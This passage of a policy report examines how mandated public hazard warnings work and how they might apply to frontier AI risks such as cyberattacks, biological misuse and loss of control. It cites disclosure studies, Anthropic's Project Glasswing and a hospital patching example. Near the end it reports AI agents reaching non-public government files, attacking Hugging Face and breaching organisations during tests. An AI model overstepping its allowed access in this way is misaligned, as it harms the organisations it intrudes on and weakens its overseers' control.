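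The law covers people who never bought anything from the business. For environmental exposures, such as fumes around a factory, a business can post signs at the public entrances to the affected area. It can instead send a notice to every occupant, or publish one in a local newspaper, every three months. The warning must name at least one chemical and the source. The business pays for the warning and risks penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation if it fails to warn. Private citizens can sue to enforce the law and keep a quarter of the penalty.

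Proposition 65 does not require the warning to say how large the exposure is or what a resident could do about it beyond avoiding the area. Putting up a sign costs much less than a lawsuit, so many businesses that are unsure whether the law applies warn just in case, as Henderson and Twerski feared. Some businesses have instead challenged particular warnings on free-speech grounds. The quarterly schedule ensures that the warning is repeated but does not make it more useful.

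| Rule | Who receives the information | What it contains | How it reaches them | How often | Who pays | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 Act: planning | State and local bodies; residents who ask | Hazardous chemicals on site | Official filings | Inventory every year | Facility; no dedicated funds for committees | Write an emergency plan |
| 1986 Act: releases | State and local bodies | Chemical, amount and precautions | Immediate notice, then a written report | After each reportable release | Facility | Alert or evacuate residents |
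| Toxics Release Inventory | Everyone | Amounts released | EPA database | Every year | Facilities and EPA | Compare factories, complain or campaign |
| Risk Management Program, 2024 rule | People within six miles who ask | Chemical hazards, accidents and emergency arrangements | Reply from the facility | Within 45 days of a request | Facility | Prepare for an accident |
| Nuclear plants | Residents within about ten miles | Alerts, radiation and protective actions | Often a booklet or calendar | Every year | Usually the operator | Shelter, leave or take iodide where supplied |
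| Gas pipelines | Residents, officials and people who dig | Location, signs of a leak and safe behaviour | Often a mailing | Every two years for residents near major lines | Operator | Leave, report a leak or check before digging |
| Seveso III, most hazardous sites | Everyone likely to be affected | Possible accidents, alarms and safe behaviour | Direct notice, plus online information | At least every five years | Depends on the country | Shelter and follow instructions |
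| Proposition 65, environmental exposures | People in the affected area | Chemical, source and type of harm | Sign, direct notice or newspaper | Every three months, or a permanent sign | Business | Avoid the area, if possible |

### When the zone is the whole world

Most of these rules define a zone, involve a public body that exists before the accident, give people something useful to do, and set a schedule. Proposition 65 warnings often give people nothing useful to do, and they are the easiest to ignore.

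The zone is the hardest of these to copy for frontier AI. A chlorine cloud thins out as it travels, but a cyberattack can reach a hospital on another continent as easily as one next door to the developer, and an outbreak of an engineered pathogen could start anywhere. A ten-mile zone around a developer's data centre would help identify the people a fire there might affect, but would be almost no use for identifying the people the model might harm.

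A zone limits the number of people to be warned and also lets the warning be specific to where they live. The American chemical zones together cover more than half the country's population, if the 177 million estimate is right, but each resident lives near particular plants, so she can learn which chemicals they hold and which siren to listen for. A warning about a possible pandemic would contain nothing specific to her street.

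A zone also limits the cost. If a booklet costs $1 to print and deliver, an operator can reach 50,000 households for $50,000. Reaching the world's roughly two billion households would cost about $2 billion, not counting translation. A website would be far cheaper, but as with the reading rooms, people would have to know to look.

Public bodies are easier to adapt because a health agency or a national cybersecurity office can understand a warning that would mean little to the public, and it can work without a defined geographic danger zone. The inactive committees show that such a body needs money and staff as well as a legal duty. It also has to pass the information on. The safety incident reports that developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53 will not protect anyone outside government unless the office acts on them or tells someone who can.

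Whether people can usefully act on a warning depends on the hazard. A hospital can update a vulnerable program, much as a resident can check for a pipeline before digging. An annual leaflet telling households that a model might help someone build a weapon would be of little use to them, like a Proposition 65 sign.

Schedules would need the least change, but a yearly one would be too slow on its own. An evacuation route can stay the same for years, whereas developers release new models several times a year and may discover a new danger between releases. The 1986 Act's notices of chemical releases are a better example to follow here, because an event triggers them. A developer could combine a yearly notice of standing risks with an immediate warning when it finds a danger that a public body or hospital can act on.

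If a major accident could affect another member state, Seveso III also requires the country where the plant stands to give that state enough information to plan and to warn its own residents. This would suit AI better than a worldwide mailing, because each government knows its own hospitals, languages and emergency services. But Seveso works this way because both countries must follow the same directive. Without a similar agreement on AI, a government warned of a danger by a developer could keep the warning to itself.

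## Checking whether public warnings change anything

A booklet about a nuclear reactor makes people safer only if someone acts differently because of it. A resident might learn the evacuation route and later use it, or a company might clean up to avoid publishing bad figures. Researchers know more about how companies respond, mainly because companies file numbers every year.

### Share prices and the first toxic-release figures

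The EPA published the first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) examined how journalists and investors reacted. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. On the day of the release, shares in the reporting companies also did worse than the market's movement would have predicted, and each company lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value as a result.

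Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day of release later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. The obvious explanation is that investors punished the dirtiest companies, which then cleaned up.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a flaw in the share-price studies. Every company's figures came out on the same day, but the studies treated the companies as independent. If the oil price also dropped that day, all the refiners' shares would fall together, so a hundred falls would be little more evidence than one. When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant effect on petroleum companies' share prices.

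Bui also doubted that disclosure caused most of the drop in pollution. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, but nobody had tracked them before 1987, so there was no earlier trend for comparison. Refineries' toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which other laws already regulated. Refineries were also cleaner in states with their own targets for toxic chemicals. She concluded that disclosure had probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments the data to regulate more strictly. But she studied only one industry, and the chemical industry, which reported the most pollution and the largest cuts, may have behaved differently.

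Other studies also suggest that investors are only part of the explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel examined thousands of plants after the EPA expanded its list of chemicals. Plants owned by private firms improved faster, although those firms had no publicly traded shares to protect.

Bui and Mayer's *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* found that even large declines in reported releases raised nearby house prices in Massachusetts by no more than 0.5%, and it questions whether the public can understand such complicated data. Nationally, news coverage of new figures in 1998 lowered house prices, but only within half a mile of the largest polluters. Whether neighbours hear about emissions depends partly on the local press. Campa's *Press and Leaks* (2012), which used data on 25,523 plants, found that a plant's emissions get more coverage when there are more newspapers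 nearby.

Pollution may also have fallen less than the reports suggest. Companies report their own releases, and Bui found many errors in the database, including totals smaller than the sum of their parts. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, who had written the 1995 share-price study, checked the reports against the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies reported.

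De Marchi and Hamilton also used Benford's law, under which about 30% of the figures in many natural sets of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Monitor readings for lead and nitric acid fitted this pattern, but the companies' figures did not, which suggests inaccurate reporting. Pollution may therefore have fallen by less than the celebrated improvement in the companies' figures.

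In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, Cohen (2001) was cautious about his own earlier result. He accepted that the inventory had led companies to pollute less, but thought nobody fully understood why, so another disclosure program might not have the same effect. He also pointed out that the figures described past pollution and took up to 18 months to appear. A frontier AI developer would mostly have to publish what its model might do, which is harder to check and much easier to dispute than how much a factory emitted last year.

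### Water suppliers that had to tell their customers

Drinking water provides better evidence because researchers had several years of data from before the disclosure rule. Suppliers had long reported violations of safety standards to regulators. In 1996 Congress amended the law to make them tell their customers too, in a yearly report that first covered 1998.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Having to mail the report to customers led the larger ones to reduce their violations by 30–44%. Their *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* reports that these suppliers had previously averaged about one violation every two years, so the reduction would mean about one every three years. More serious health violations fell by 40–57%.

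Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, repeated the exercise with 46,900 suppliers across the country, using data from 1990 to 2001. The law set different requirements for suppliers of different sizes:

| People served | How customers get the report |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | On request |
| 501–9,999 | In a local newspaper or similar public place |
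| 10,000–99,999 | By mail |
| 100,000 or more | By mail and online |

The researchers matched suppliers above each threshold with similar ones below it, then compared how their health violations changed. At the newspaper threshold, average yearly violations per supplier fell by 0.023 among those that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 among those that did not. The difference of 0.039 is about 31% of the publishing group's earlier average of 0.127. After adjusting for other differences between suppliers, the researchers estimated an overall reduction of about 33%, which lasted for at least the four years they could observe.

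They found less reliable evidence that mailing reports or posting them online helped further, and concluded that disclosing the information mattered more than the method. However, even the smallest suppliers had to give a report to anyone who asked, so the newspaper comparison suggests that publishing the information does more than providing it only on request. This counts against rules like the EPA's 2024 rule for chemical plants, under which neighbours must ask for information.

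It is less clear why the suppliers improved. In the Massachusetts work, Bennear and Olmstead thought the likely reason was political pressure from customers. The national study makes that less likely, because it found no sign that suppliers responded differently according to their customers' income, race or politics. Market pressure also seems unlikely, because customers could not switch suppliers and could replace only a tiny share of the water they use with bottled water. Baker and colleagues now think suppliers probably learned from preparing the reports and improved their procedures, but they could not test this. The earlier work had dismissed that explanation because suppliers were already collecting the data.

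The violations data are also incomplete. A government audit estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the EPA. Earlier research found suppliers timing or choosing their water samples to avoid detecting violations, and checking for this nationally would have meant going through paper records for more than 46,000 suppliers. Disinfectant kills microbes but creates chemicals that may cause cancer, so a supplier could also reduce one kind of violation by risking another. Baker and colleagues were able to test for this and found no evidence of it.

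### The warnings that companies avoided printing

*Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) looks for effects of Proposition 65, California's law on warnings about listed chemicals, in people's blood and urine. It compares levels of 37 chemicals in Californians and other Americans, using samples collected between 1999 and 2016 by a national health survey of about 5,000 people a year.

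Chemical levels generally fell across the country whether or not a chemical was on California's list, so the law does not explain the whole decline. Median levels of bisphenol A, which manufacturers use in plastics, fell by 15% after California listed it. Over the same period, levels of bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that was not listed, rose by 20%. Some manufacturers had probably replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S.

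Only 11 of the listed chemicals had samples from before and after listing, according to Scientific American. Also, when a company changes a product because of Proposition 65, it usually sells the new version everywhere. People outside California benefit too, which shrinks the difference that a comparison between states can detect. Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024) quotes Knox as saying that the national declines were "driven in part by Proposition 65". That is plausible, but the measurements alone do not establish it.

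Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues at Silent Spring Institute interviewed 32 businesses about how California's warning law affected their decisions. The Spokesman-Review reported that 78% of the interviewees said the law had prompted them to reformulate products. They wanted to avoid lawsuits and having to tell customers that a product contained something that causes cancer. According to the institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law*, this was the first study to use in-depth interviews across different industries to examine the law's effect on such decisions.

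Thirty-two businesses is a small sample, and people may describe their employer's motives too kindly. The interviews also cannot show how much of the effect came from the warning rather than the threat of being sued. Still, they suggest that a warning rule can protect people who never read a warning, because a company may remove the danger to avoid printing one.

AI developers could respond in a similar way. If a developer had to publish every test in which its model gave useful help with a pathogen, it might work harder to block such help before release. It might also neglect a similar danger that the law doesn't cover, as the plastics manufacturers seem to have done.

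### What people do with a warning

Most studies of people who receive warnings are about product labels. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (1997), by Eli Cox and three colleagues, combines the results of earlier experiments and concludes that warnings do increase safe behavior, although the effect varies a lot between studies. Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main's *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (2004) treats noticing, understanding, remembering and obeying a label as separate outcomes. This is sensible because people may notice a label without changing what they do. Argo and Main found that the effort a precaution takes affects whether people comply.

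In a 1989 set of experiments by Michael Wogalter and colleagues, volunteers doing a chemistry task read a warning to wear a mask and gloves. They were much more likely to obey if the equipment was close at hand than if they had to go and get it. They also tended to copy someone they saw obey or ignore the warning.

These volunteers had the product in front of them and were about to use it, when a warning is most likely to work. A non-user may receive a warning months before any danger, or never receive one, so these results give non-users little help in arguing for the heeding presumption.

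People who live near nuclear plants are a better comparison. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported that people within ten miles of a plant were generally well informed about emergency procedures and likely to follow instructions. Federal agencies had not studied what people further away knew. The result is encouraging for the yearly mailings, but it is based mostly on what people said they would do.

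During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but a survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that about 144,000 had left. The warning changed behaviour, but a planner who had counted only the intended recipients would have greatly underestimated the traffic.

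Pipeline operators have to check on their own notices. Under their industry standard, they should evaluate four things:

- how many of the intended people the notices reached;
- whether those people understood them;
- whether they behaved as the notices advised;
- whether accidents, such as damage by people digging, became less common.

An operator can do well on the first two measures without reducing the danger. A survey in which most residents remember a leaflet is little evidence of whether they would leave if they smelled a leak. Residents' behavior before digging is easier to check, because someone can count their calls asking for underground lines to be marked.

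### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to seek immediate shelter and added, "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent it by mistake, and a correction reached the same phones 38 minutes later.

Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018 was delivered without difficulty, but it did not say where to shelter or what to do if there was nowhere suitable. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sorted Twitter posts from that day by theme. While the alert was in force, people were trying to understand it, checking whether it was real and passing it on. After the correction, new themes appeared, including anger, distrust of the authorities and complaints that people had not known how to respond.

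Nickolas Jones and Roxane Silver measured anxious language in Twitter posts from Hawaii before, during and after the alert. Anxiety rose while people waited, and it stayed higher after the correction among those who had seemed calm beforehand. Twitter users are not typical of the whole population, and neither study shows how many people took shelter. But both show harms that a count of delivered alerts would miss.

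Repeated false alarms may do more lasting damage. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across parts of the United States that had different rates of false warnings. In areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between areas, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people than otherwise expected. The most likely reason is that people had stopped taking the warnings seriously.

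A developer that publicly warned of a possible attack involving its model might never know whether the warning had prevented the attack or no attack had been coming. The public would probably assume that none had been coming. Tornado forecasters, by contrast, find out within hours whether they were right.

### Does mandated disclosure work at all?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that most people do not read the information companies must disclose, do not understand it if they do, and rarely use it to make better decisions. Each new form may look reasonable by itself, but people also face all the earlier ones. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure seems to cost little and hardly anyone objects to it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would mostly replace disclosure with simple advice or direct regulation.

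This resembles Henderson and Twerski's complaint about overlong product warnings but goes further, because a shorter form would not help someone who does not want to make the decision at all.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil took a more hopeful view in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when the information is "embedded" in decisions that people already make, and when the company can see those decisions and has reason to respond. Their favourite example is the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Diners see it while choosing where to eat, the letter grade is easy to understand, and the owner notices if customers stay away.

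The evidence that restaurant grade cards reduce illness has become weaker. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County introduced the cards. Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and attributed most of the apparent effect to a salmonella outbreak in southern California, which had raised admissions before the cards and then faded. They found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Researchers can misjudge the effect of these cards even with thousands of hospital records, so claims about warnings that are much harder to study call for caution.

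The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize disclosures that try to make an ordinary person an expert for one decision. The water reports may have worked because the supplier responded, even if almost no customer read them. Fung, Graham and Weil's condition also explains why a notice can help a hospital technician but not a patient. The technician already decides every week which programs to update, while nothing the patient does in an ordinary week depends on which AI model exists.

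### Messages about AI risk

Researchers know more about how warnings affect people's opinions of AI than about what people do afterwards. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested critics' claim that talk of extinction makes people forget about present problems such as bias. Their three online experiments had 10,800 participants in total and used news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

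The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. So a company cannot easily justify staying quiet about catastrophic risk by claiming that a warning would make people worry less about other harms.

But the experiments measured worry shortly after participants read a headline. They did not test whether the worry lasted a month or led anyone to change a password, write to a legislator or stop using a product. Participants in an online study also have to look at the headline, whereas most people would scroll past a real notice.

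Many Americans were already uneasy about AI before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of US adults said they felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another general warning would therefore tell many people something they already partly believe.

Even when a message makes people intend to act, many don't. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments, mostly about health, that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but behaviour shifted by only about a third. These experiments promoted specific actions, such as exercising or using condoms, so the gap would probably be larger for a warning about AI that suggested no specific action.

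### Three questions to ask before sending a warning

Anyone who designs or demands a public warning should first be able to say who would act differently because of it, how to observe that change, and what result would show that the warning had failed.

| Warning | Who would act differently? | How could anyone tell? | What would show failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline notice | Residents about to dig | Count requests to mark underground lines | No more requests than in similar areas without a mailing |
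| Published water violations | The supplier | Independent water tests | Violations fall only in the supplier's own reports |
| Private message to hospitals about a vulnerable program | Staff who install updates | Scan the internet for old versions | Old versions disappear no faster than before |
| Public notice that a model might help someone start a pandemic | Unclear | Surveys would show only concern | Nobody can say until the notice asks for an action |

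The last warning fails the first question. Its supporters could defend it by arguing that it would put pressure on the developer, but then they should name the change they expect, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release, and arrange for an outsider to check whether it happens.

To find out whether warnings about frontier AI work, researchers would need to measure something that ought to reduce the danger, such as how quickly hospitals update their software, rather than count catastrophes. The national water study could count health violations because it covered 46,900 suppliers and about 7% of the yearly records showed a violation, so a drop of a third was visible. There are only a few frontier developers, and a catastrophe may never happen even if the warnings are useless, so ten years without one would prove very little.

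A developer can test some effects of a warning by randomly varying how it is delivered. If a danger affected 1,000 hospitals, leaving half of them unwarned for an experiment would be wrong, but the developer could email all of them and also telephone a random half. If, after two weeks, 40% of the hospitals that got a call have updated the program and 30% of the others have, the calls produced about 50 extra updates. With groups of 500, the margin of error on that ten-point difference is about six points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though it could easily explain a three-point difference.

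This would show whether the calls helped. To learn whether the email helped, the developer would also need to know how fast hospitals were updating before it sent anything. It should decide in advance how small an improvement would count as failure, because afterwards almost any company can find a number that makes its warning look successful.

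## Matching each AI hazard to the people who can act on a warning

A developer that wants to warn non-users has to decide, for each hazard, who could reduce the harm, what they would need to know and how early.

| Hazard | Who could reduce the harm | What they need to know | Notice they need | What is left for an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | People who maintain the vulnerable software, then organisations that run it | Which software, how urgent the danger is, how to fix or disconnect it | Weeks or months before attackers learn of the flaw | Install updates, keep copies of important records |
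| Biological misuse | DNA-synthesis firms | What kinds of order their checks could miss | Months before the model's release | Nothing |
| Biological misuse | Public-health agencies | Which threats have become more likely | Months, or years for new stockpiles | Follow health advice once an outbreak starts |
| Loss of control | The developer's staff, data-centre operators, other developers, security agencies | How to recognise the model's activity and shut it off | Before anyone runs the model | Almost nothing |
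| Incident under way | The organisation affected and its national cyber agency | What happened, when, and whether it has stopped | Hours after the developer finds out | Change passwords if their data leaked |

The notice periods are rough estimates. We have more evidence about cyberattacks than about the other hazards, because one developer tried to warn defenders on a large scale in 2026.

### Early access for software defenders

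Usually only the people who maintain a program can write a patch to fix it. The organisations that run the program then have to install the patch, and their patients and customers depend on both groups.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme, lists the outside launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits in total.

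The partners had a short head start to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have one within 6 to 12 months.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an Anthropic (2026) update also titled *Project Glasswing*. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of a limited number of partners.

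Patching was much slower where volunteers had to do it. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often unpaid. By late May, it had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had patched 75. Such a flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The backlog then grew. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public record, against 37,966 findings. That is about 0.6%, but the comparison is unfair to Anthropic because the larger number appears to be what Anthropic (2026) calls candidates, meaning every suspected flaw before anybody has checked it. Garrity's figures imply that Anthropic had told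 maintainers about roughly 5,100 distinct flaws, and 217 is about 4% of those. Some maintainers also patch flaws without announcing it. Even so, 4% is low after seven months of warnings, and it suggests that a developer should ask whether a recipient has the staff to act as well as the ability.

Anthropic also has too few people to check possible vulnerabilities. By October, it had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company began sending unchecked findings to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which warns them sooner but leaves them to work out whether the findings are correct.

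Maintainers disagree about whether this helps. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, got 45 reports, examined 34 and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said Anthropic's raw reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), which quotes Arapov, also reports that outside testers checked 97 findings. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was wrong. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, which may partly explain why their results were much better than Stenberg's.

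### Who heard later, or not at all

The most surprising omission was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government agency that warns hospitals, banks and power companies about cyber threats. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, but two unnamed sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in April that the agency had no access to the model. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce. Defense One (2026) reported in June that the agency had recently received access, but that the White House had not yet decided how it should use the model. Even if a developer warns an intermediary in that state, the intermediary may be slow to pass the warning on.

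The first group of partners also included few makers of the equipment that controls pumps, turbines and power lines. Representatives of such manufacturers complained about this at private meetings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). They had a good argument for early notice, because operators often cannot shut down a water plant to install a patch, so they need more time than an office would.

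Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. ComplexDiscovery lists reported members in 14 countries. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first 200 recipients by the number of people an attack could affect is sensible, but no rural hospital would qualify. A former CISA employee writes in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that the programme leaves regional hospitals and small water utilities "entirely unserved".

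This criticism is partly right. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft patches Windows, and it probably has nobody who could use Mythos. It mainly needs a clear notice and someone to install the update. The case for direct access is stronger for companies that write specialised software for small hospitals and utilities, since no large partner will find the flaws in that software for them. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 partners are at most one in a thousand of these. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme that security teams, infrastructure operators and maintainers can apply to.

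The US government can also cut off foreign organisations' access to American models. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) describes an order of 12 June that suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, a model based on Mythos with added safeguards. A French hospital's protection should not depend on whether its software supplier may use an American model. A developer can reduce this dependence by sending the supplier details of a flaw even when it cannot give the supplier access to the model.

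### How much notice 5,000 hospitals need

Suppose that 5,000 hospitals run a vulnerable backup program like the one in the stroke patient's case. The example makes these assumptions, and all the numbers are invented:

- A patch is ready, and every hospital hears about it on the same day.
- Each week, the same share of the hospitals that are still vulnerable installs it.
- Attackers know nothing about the flaw until the period of notice ends.

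The number still exposed is then

> **5,000 × (1 − weekly share)^weeks**

which gives these results, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Share patched each week | After 2 weeks' notice | After 6 weeks' notice | After 12 weeks' notice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 4,510 | 3,680 | 2,700 |
| 10% | 4,050 | 2,660 | 1,410 |
| 20% | 3,200 | 1,310 | 340 |

The 5% row may be the most realistic. At that rate, half the hospitals are still exposed after about three months. Poireault's magazine reported in October that, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, organisations typically take that long to patch exploited flaws. Moody's looked at organisations of many kinds, so hospitals may be faster or slower. In any given month, close to 40% of the organisations it studied had gone more than 45 days without fixing a flaw that attackers were known to use, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter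 Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*.

Doubling the patching rate protects slightly more hospitals than doubling the notice. If 10% of the hospitals still unpatched install the fix each week, 12 weeks' notice leaves 1,410 exposed. At 20% a week, six weeks' notice leaves 1,310. A developer that cannot keep a flaw secret for three months could instead pay for telephone calls or technicians to speed up patching.

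The figures in the table also depend on the warning reaching all 5,000 hospitals. If the developer relies on a hospital association that contacts only 4,000 members, the other 1,000 hospitals do nothing. If 20% of the informed hospitals still exposed act each week, the total number exposed after 12 weeks is about 1,270 instead of about 340. The faster the informed hospitals act, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from the uninformed ones.

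The assumption about attackers is the least safe. Once a flaw is public, attackers can move much faster than a hospital. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher says his team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after disclosure. A patch can also reveal the flaw to anyone who studies what changed. Many attackers start before a patch exists. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites an estimate that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before a patch was available. That average presumably covers only flaws that attackers did use, so it does not mean that they already know about every undisclosed flaw.

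The software industry's usual compromise is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. If the hospitals install the patch at a rate of 5% a week, more than 3,500 of them would still be exposed 45 days after its release. Until they install it, those hospitals would have to rely on disconnecting the program from the internet, the other precaution in the private message.

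### Telling the victim of an incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test reached non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that Services Australia runs. The Australian government did not hear from OpenAI about the breach for 84 days. The government says the agent accessed no personal information.

| Date | What happened | Days after access |
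|---|---|---:|
| 18 June | The agent reaches the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the national cyber centre | 89 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the cyber security coordinator hear of it | 93 |
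| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 96 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 98 |

Most of these dates come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which puts the breach on 19 June, Australian time. The Prime Minister's office learned of it 93 days later. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and officials then took nine days to tell the people in charge.

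In the email, OpenAI described the flaw, said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information, and offered supporting evidence and a briefing. But it sent the email to a mailbox for tips from the public, which also received hoaxes and was checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing, 12 days after the email.

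OpenAI had a much better opportunity to tell someone senior about the breach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but it did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, later said that a company should report an incident promptly, completely and to the right place. He told reporters that OpenAI's notice did not meet that standard, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

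OpenAI said it had spent the time after August "validating and investigating the facts", which delayed the notice, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was better to send partial information than to wait. This seems right for a notice to one victim. If OpenAI had written in August that an agent might have reached private files, and been wrong, Services Australia would have lost a few hours' work. An agency cannot close a security hole it does not know about, and Kwon agreed that this one might have gone undiscovered without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his testimony and adds that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

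Hugging Face, by contrast, did not need a warning from the developer. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The developer's notice matters most to victims that are least able to detect a breach themselves, such as a government statistics site, which may never notice an intruder that a technology company may detect within days.

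On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public disclosure came about three months after the earliest test, but the three organisations may have been told earlier in private. A useful incident report would give the date when the developer learned of the breach and the date when it told each victim.

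Those dates should usually differ from the date of publication. OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". Delaying a public report makes sense while the victim still has a vulnerability to fix, but that vulnerability is also a reason to tell the victim immediately.

### What biologists and health officials can use

DNA-synthesis firms make DNA to order for laboratories. Many compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, so they can sometimes stop an attacker from getting the material he needs.

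Developers usually report a model's increased biological capability in a system card or a post about safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and it released the model with extra protections. A DNA synthesis firm could infer from this that the danger had increased, but not which orders to examine more closely, and health officials had no particular disease to prepare for.

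Some of this vagueness is deliberate, for the same reason that the message to the hospitals was private. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that AI design software could alter known toxins so that the programs that check DNA orders often missed them. Before publishing, they privately shared the details with synthesis firms, the makers of those programs and US officials. They also helped improve the programs, which then caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

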